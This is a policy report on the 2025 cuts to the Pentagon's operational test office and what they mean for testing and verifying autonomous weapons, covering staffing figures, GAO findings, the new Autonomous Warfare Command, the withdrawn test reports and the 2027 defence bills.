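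A government could also keep unregistered weapons. Gubrud and Altmann expected national intelligence services to notice any large secret programme, because effective autonomous weapons need extensive trials. Their argument is more convincing for swarms of aircraft than for a software update tested in a simulator. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) still argues that secure records could help to prove human control.

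Even if this system worked perfectly, inspectors would learn whether a person ordered the attack, but not how often the weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank, which an operational test would measure. For weapons that a treaty allowed to attack by themselves, such as guns that defend ships against missiles, a foreign verifier would need test results as well. Governments are unlikely to share those with a possible enemy, since knowing the weapon's error rate under jamming would help the enemy defeat it.

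Some arms treaties have no verification. Gubrud and Altmann pointed out that governments regularly respect the ban on blinding lasers, which has no compliance measures. But they expected some autonomous weapons to be militarily important, which would make cheating more tempting.

The blinding laser ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In 2019 its members endorsed a set of guiding principles, one of which calls for risk assessment and mitigation during design, development, testing and deployment. The principles aren't binding, and they don't specify how much testing is enough or who should check it.

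The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and any member can block a decision (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)).

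The conference therefore left testing and verification unsettled, though the experts may still include both in their draft. By the end of November 2026, governments hadn't agreed on a common test standard for autonomous weapons or on a right to inspect each other's weapons.

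## Does the Pentagon's test office have the means to do this work?

The test office kept its legal powers in 2025 but lost most of the people who used them. By January 2026 it had about half as many authorised civilian posts as before the cuts and about a third fewer programmes to oversee. The remaining staff can probably still supervise tests of the largest weapons, though less thoroughly than before, but they are unlikely to keep up with dozens of cheap autonomous weapons whose software changes every two weeks.

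### The memo of 27 May 2025

Secretary Hegseth ordered the cuts in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He told the office to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law. It could keep 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with at most one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service. Civilians without one of the 30 posts would receive a dismissal notice within seven days and go on leave. Those employed by the Army, Navy or Air Force would return to their services. Carroll Quade, a Navy test official, took over as acting head.

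The memo also ended all contractor support within seven days. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary. This was a serious loss because the office relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research centre, to analyse test results and store the raw data.

Hegseth wrote that the changes would save more than $300 million a year, but the memo gives no breakdown. Salaries can account for only a small part of that. The highest published count of civilian posts cut is 96, which would save $24 million a year even at $250,000 each. The rest would have to come from contractors and other spending. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked who had produced the estimate.

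### The case for a smaller office

Hegseth argued mainly that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The memo left the office's legal duties in place, and the services still employ the troops and engineers who run the tests, so cutting the office doesn't by itself cancel any test flights. If Army evaluators and the test office both analyse the same 22 flights of the loitering munition, the second analysis takes time and may add nothing.

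Delay can also lead to deaths. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). He meant that the Pentagon would accept more bad purchases so that troops didn't have to fight with old equipment. This argument is strong for drones, because a late test report may describe software that nobody uses any more.

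Quade thought better planning could also make up for some of the lost staff. In DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2025, he proposed greatly reducing, or even eliminating, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Evaluators would use data from throughout a weapon's life, and makers would build diagnostics into the software to reveal faults early. GAO agreed that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

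But somebody has to decide which of those data to trust. When the Navy offered flights of Boeing's prototype as evidence about the MQ-25 tanker, the test office knew enough about both aircraft to reject that evidence. An official with too many programmes, some in an unfamiliar field, might have accepted it. If the office uses more contractor data, it will need to make more of these judgements with fewer people.

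A second analysis is also less wasteful when the agency that did the first answers to the service that wants the weapon. The services may not have testers to spare. Warren and Norcross write that the services are reducing their own test capabilities, but give no figures.

### How many people are left

GAO's audit of June 2026 gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office:

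| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Staffing has recovered unevenly. The cyber programme has regained nearly all its posts, but the land area, which would probably oversee an infantry munition, has five of its original 19. Military Times reported that the office also closed a directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies. The office wrote the Pentagon's manual on testing AI, which still has no procedure for reinforcement learning or generative AI. It isn't clear who at the office would now write one.

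News reports and letters give several other figures, which look contradictory mainly because they count different things:

| Before | After | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 30 | Authorised civilian posts, including 20 vacancies, in GAO's briefing slides |
| 89 | 30, later 45 | Authorised civilian posts in GAO's table by unit |
| 94 | 45 | People at work before the cut (82 civilians and 12 military), and the 30 civilians and 15 military staff that the memo allowed |
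| 265 | 173 | Programmes on the oversight list in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to GAO |
| 251 | 152 | Programmes on the list before and after the cut, according to POGO |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the vacancies, and a defence official quoted in Military Times gave the count of 94. The figure of 126 may be higher than 89 because it includes civilians whom the services employed, but that is a guess. The number 45 appears twice by coincidence, once for civilians and military staff together and once for civilian posts alone.

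The oversight list shrank by 35% in GAO's count and 39% in POGO's. The counts probably differ because the office updates the list at irregular intervals, so the total depends on which versions one compares.

### What the auditors found

The office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons programmes, told GAO that the cuts had left them with more programmes, programmes in fields where they had no expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. This is a problem for testing autonomous weapons, because testers need someone who can tell whether the jamming in a test plan resembles an enemy's.

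A rough calculation supports the officers' complaint about workload. Before the cuts, the four warfare areas had 62 posts for 265 programmes, or about four programmes per post. Afterwards, they had 17 posts for 173 programmes, or about ten per post. By January 2026, they had 28 posts, or about six programmes per post.

Autonomous weapons would add to this load. Suppose an officer needs two working days to check whether an update to the munition requires new tests. With 26 updates a year, the checks would take 52 days, almost a quarter of a working year. An officer doing nothing else could follow four such munitions, and the five people in the land area could together follow about twenty.

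The loss of contractors had a more immediate effect. Stopping work on IDA's contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, according to GAO. The Director has a legal right to see any Pentagon data the office needs, but that right was of little use while the data was in a contractor's system. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

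The remaining staff also have less standing in disputes. The office's deputy directors used to rank roughly with two-star generals. Action officers several steps lower now fill those roles on top of their own work, though the Director told GAO of plans to make them senior supervisory posts. An action officer who objects to a weak test plan may have to argue with a far more senior general.

GAO concluded that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. It did not report a case where this had happened, but that is little reassurance so soon after the cuts. A weapon whose test plan the office checked poorly in late 2025 might not reach troops for years, and undocumented shortfalls are hard to find.

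### Weapons bought by rapid routes

Some programmes left the oversight list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled by the Pentagon. Others left because the test office decided that its oversight was no longer necessary. Warren and Norcross have asked how much the staff cuts influenced those decisions. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that the office, which was created partly because of the M16, stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new rifle.

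Many other weapons never get onto the list. The Pentagon buys a growing share of its weapons through the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps to develop prototypes or field weapons quickly. In February 2026 the test office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. The law on the office's duties doesn't mention the middle tier by name. Action officers told GAO they worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire testing.

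A low share doesn't prove that anyone is avoiding tests, because some of the 110 efforts may be early prototypes with little to test. Many of the efforts have nothing to do with autonomy, but the middle tier suits autonomous weapons because their makers often have a working prototype before the Pentagon places an order.

If the Army bought the loitering munition this way and it stayed off the list, Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic tests, but the Army would judge them itself. The senior officials who review autonomous weapons before fielding would then be the main outside check, and they would rely mostly on the Army's account of its own tests.

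### Which autonomous systems are on the list?

It is difficult for outsiders to find out how many autonomous weapons the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) oversees. In July 2026, its *Publications* page linked to a public oversight list dated 14 May and to a version updated weekly that only holders of a military identity card could open. By the end of August only the restricted link was left, according to POGO, which has archived the older lists it could find. There doesn't seem to be a public count of the autonomous weapons on the list. Nor could readers identify them from programme names alone, because the same drone can be semi-autonomous with one version of its software and autonomous with the next.

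The office's annual report for fiscal year 2025 includes chapters on the MQ-25 and the Army's air-launched drones, neither of which is a weapon. It also includes a chapter on modernising Aegis, which Navy crews can set to fire automatically. The office evaluated these systems that year, but they may no longer be on the list.

Aegis is expensive enough to come under the office's oversight by default, but a cheap attack drone could make more decisions by itself than Aegis does and still fall below the cost threshold.

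### Who will test for the new command?

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command will have "service-like authorities". The Pentagon wants to establish it by 1 October 2027 and needs legislation from Congress to do so.

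The announcement left open who will test the command's weapons. Each service has its own test agency, so the command's "service-like authorities" could include one. In the meantime, Project Agincourt is to prepare for the command by trying out a faster way to buy weapons. One of the project's two leaders, Owen West, also runs the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. If a task force under the project also runs the operational tests, as the National Law Review expected, West would be involved in both buying and testing.

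The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would create a similar command. PRIA's summary of the bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, describes the commander as the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The commander could also buy limited numbers of prototypes and test equipment, with no contract above $20 million. A Senate staff member told Defense One that these powers were for experimenting with emerging weapons.

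A single test organisation for autonomous weapons could hire specialists in machine learning, build one set of simulators and apply the same standard to an Army munition and a Navy drone boat. At present, each service has to find its own experts. But the commander would also be responsible for "all functions relating to robotic and autonomous systems", according to the bill's text as quoted in AFA's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision*. A commander who has trained troops to use a drone and promised it to other commands will find it hard to report that the drone doesn't work. AFA, an association that supports the Air Force and Space Force, objects for a different reason, which is that the command would separate drones from the commanders responsible for the fight.

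The commander would apparently take over the work of a service test agency but not that of the test office, which would still approve test plans for major programmes. The test office would be the only tester outside the command with a say in those programmes, and it would need people who understand autonomy well enough to disagree with the command's specialists.

### The withdrawn reports

On 30 July 2026 the test office's new Director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a Common Access Card, an identity card the Pentagon issues to military, government and some contractor staff after a background check. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

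The concern has some basis. One report might mention that a ship's defences had faced only simple targets, another that a radar often broke down, and a third which ships carried both systems. A language model could find and combine such details in thousands of pages much faster than a person could.

But withdrawing reports that have been public for years does little to stop this, since any serious adversary will already have copies. And on 17 August POGO found the files still available on the same Pentagon website to anyone who knew the addresses. The security argument is stronger for future reports, but the law already lets the office put sensitive findings in a classified version.

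Section 139 requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls", but does not require putting it online. POGO's legal objection is that a separate law does, because it requires the Pentagon to post on a publicly accessible website the reports it must by law submit to Congress. Greg Williams of POGO called the wording "extraordinarily plain". The Pentagon replied that access was "not restricted for defence partners", which does not address public access.

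Officials previously took the reports offline for a short time after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but still gave printed copies to news organisations. At her nomination hearing in 2025, Henninger promised Warren that the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

For autonomous weapons, the reports are useful even when they contain no verdict, because the office used them to record many of the gaps in test evidence, targets and ranges described earlier. Without them, outsiders would have to rely more on makers' claims and journalists' visits to exercises. GAO's yearly reviews could provide some of the missing information, but earlier in 2026 defence officials also blocked publication of GAO's annual report on the F-35, for the first time in more than 20 years.

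### What Congress has done

Congress responded to the staff cuts with section 904 of the defence act of December 2025, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office. The section doesn't set a minimum staff size or budget, so the Pentagon can argue that a smaller sum is enough.

The Pentagon's 2027 budget proposal would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to a Responsible Statecraft article summarised in Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*. The summary doesn't specify which year's budget the cut is measured against, which matters because the 2025 reorganisation had already reduced the office's budget by nearly 80%, according to Military Times. Over the same period, the Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion in total. It is hard to see how an office with staff working outside their expertise could do all its duties with a much smaller budget, unless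 Congress also reduced those duties.

Congress has also had trouble getting information. In a statement accompanying the 2026 spending act, lawmakers told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. It hadn't done so by May 2026, and in June it was still analysing its workforce and workload. In their letter, Warren and Norcross asked 26 questions, with a deadline of 26 August, and urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the reports.

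GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked Congress whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes, and whether the deputy directors should regain their senior rank. It also asked whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data, so that testers don't lose access because of a contract dispute or a budget cut.

The 2027 defence policy bills cover some of these issues. According to Bill Sponsor's lists of their sections, the House version has a section on the deputy directors, and the Senate version has one on "improving" the alternative test pathway, which lets a programme skip the initial operational test. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House bill would also create a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities found in testing or use. Testers could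 learn from these reports which faults to look for in the next weapon.

According to PRIA's summary, the Senate bill would also require the Pentagon to apply rules on testing, verification and human oversight before it prototypes, formally develops or fields weapons with autonomy or AI. Directive 3000.09 already covers much of this, but the Secretary can change a directive without asking Congress. A law would be harder to undo, though somebody would still have to check that the services obeyed it.

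The House passed its bill on 22 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed in a 50 to 46 vote to open debate on its own version, over objections to military action involving Iran and to the size of the budget. The two chambers must agree on a single text before any of these changes can become law.
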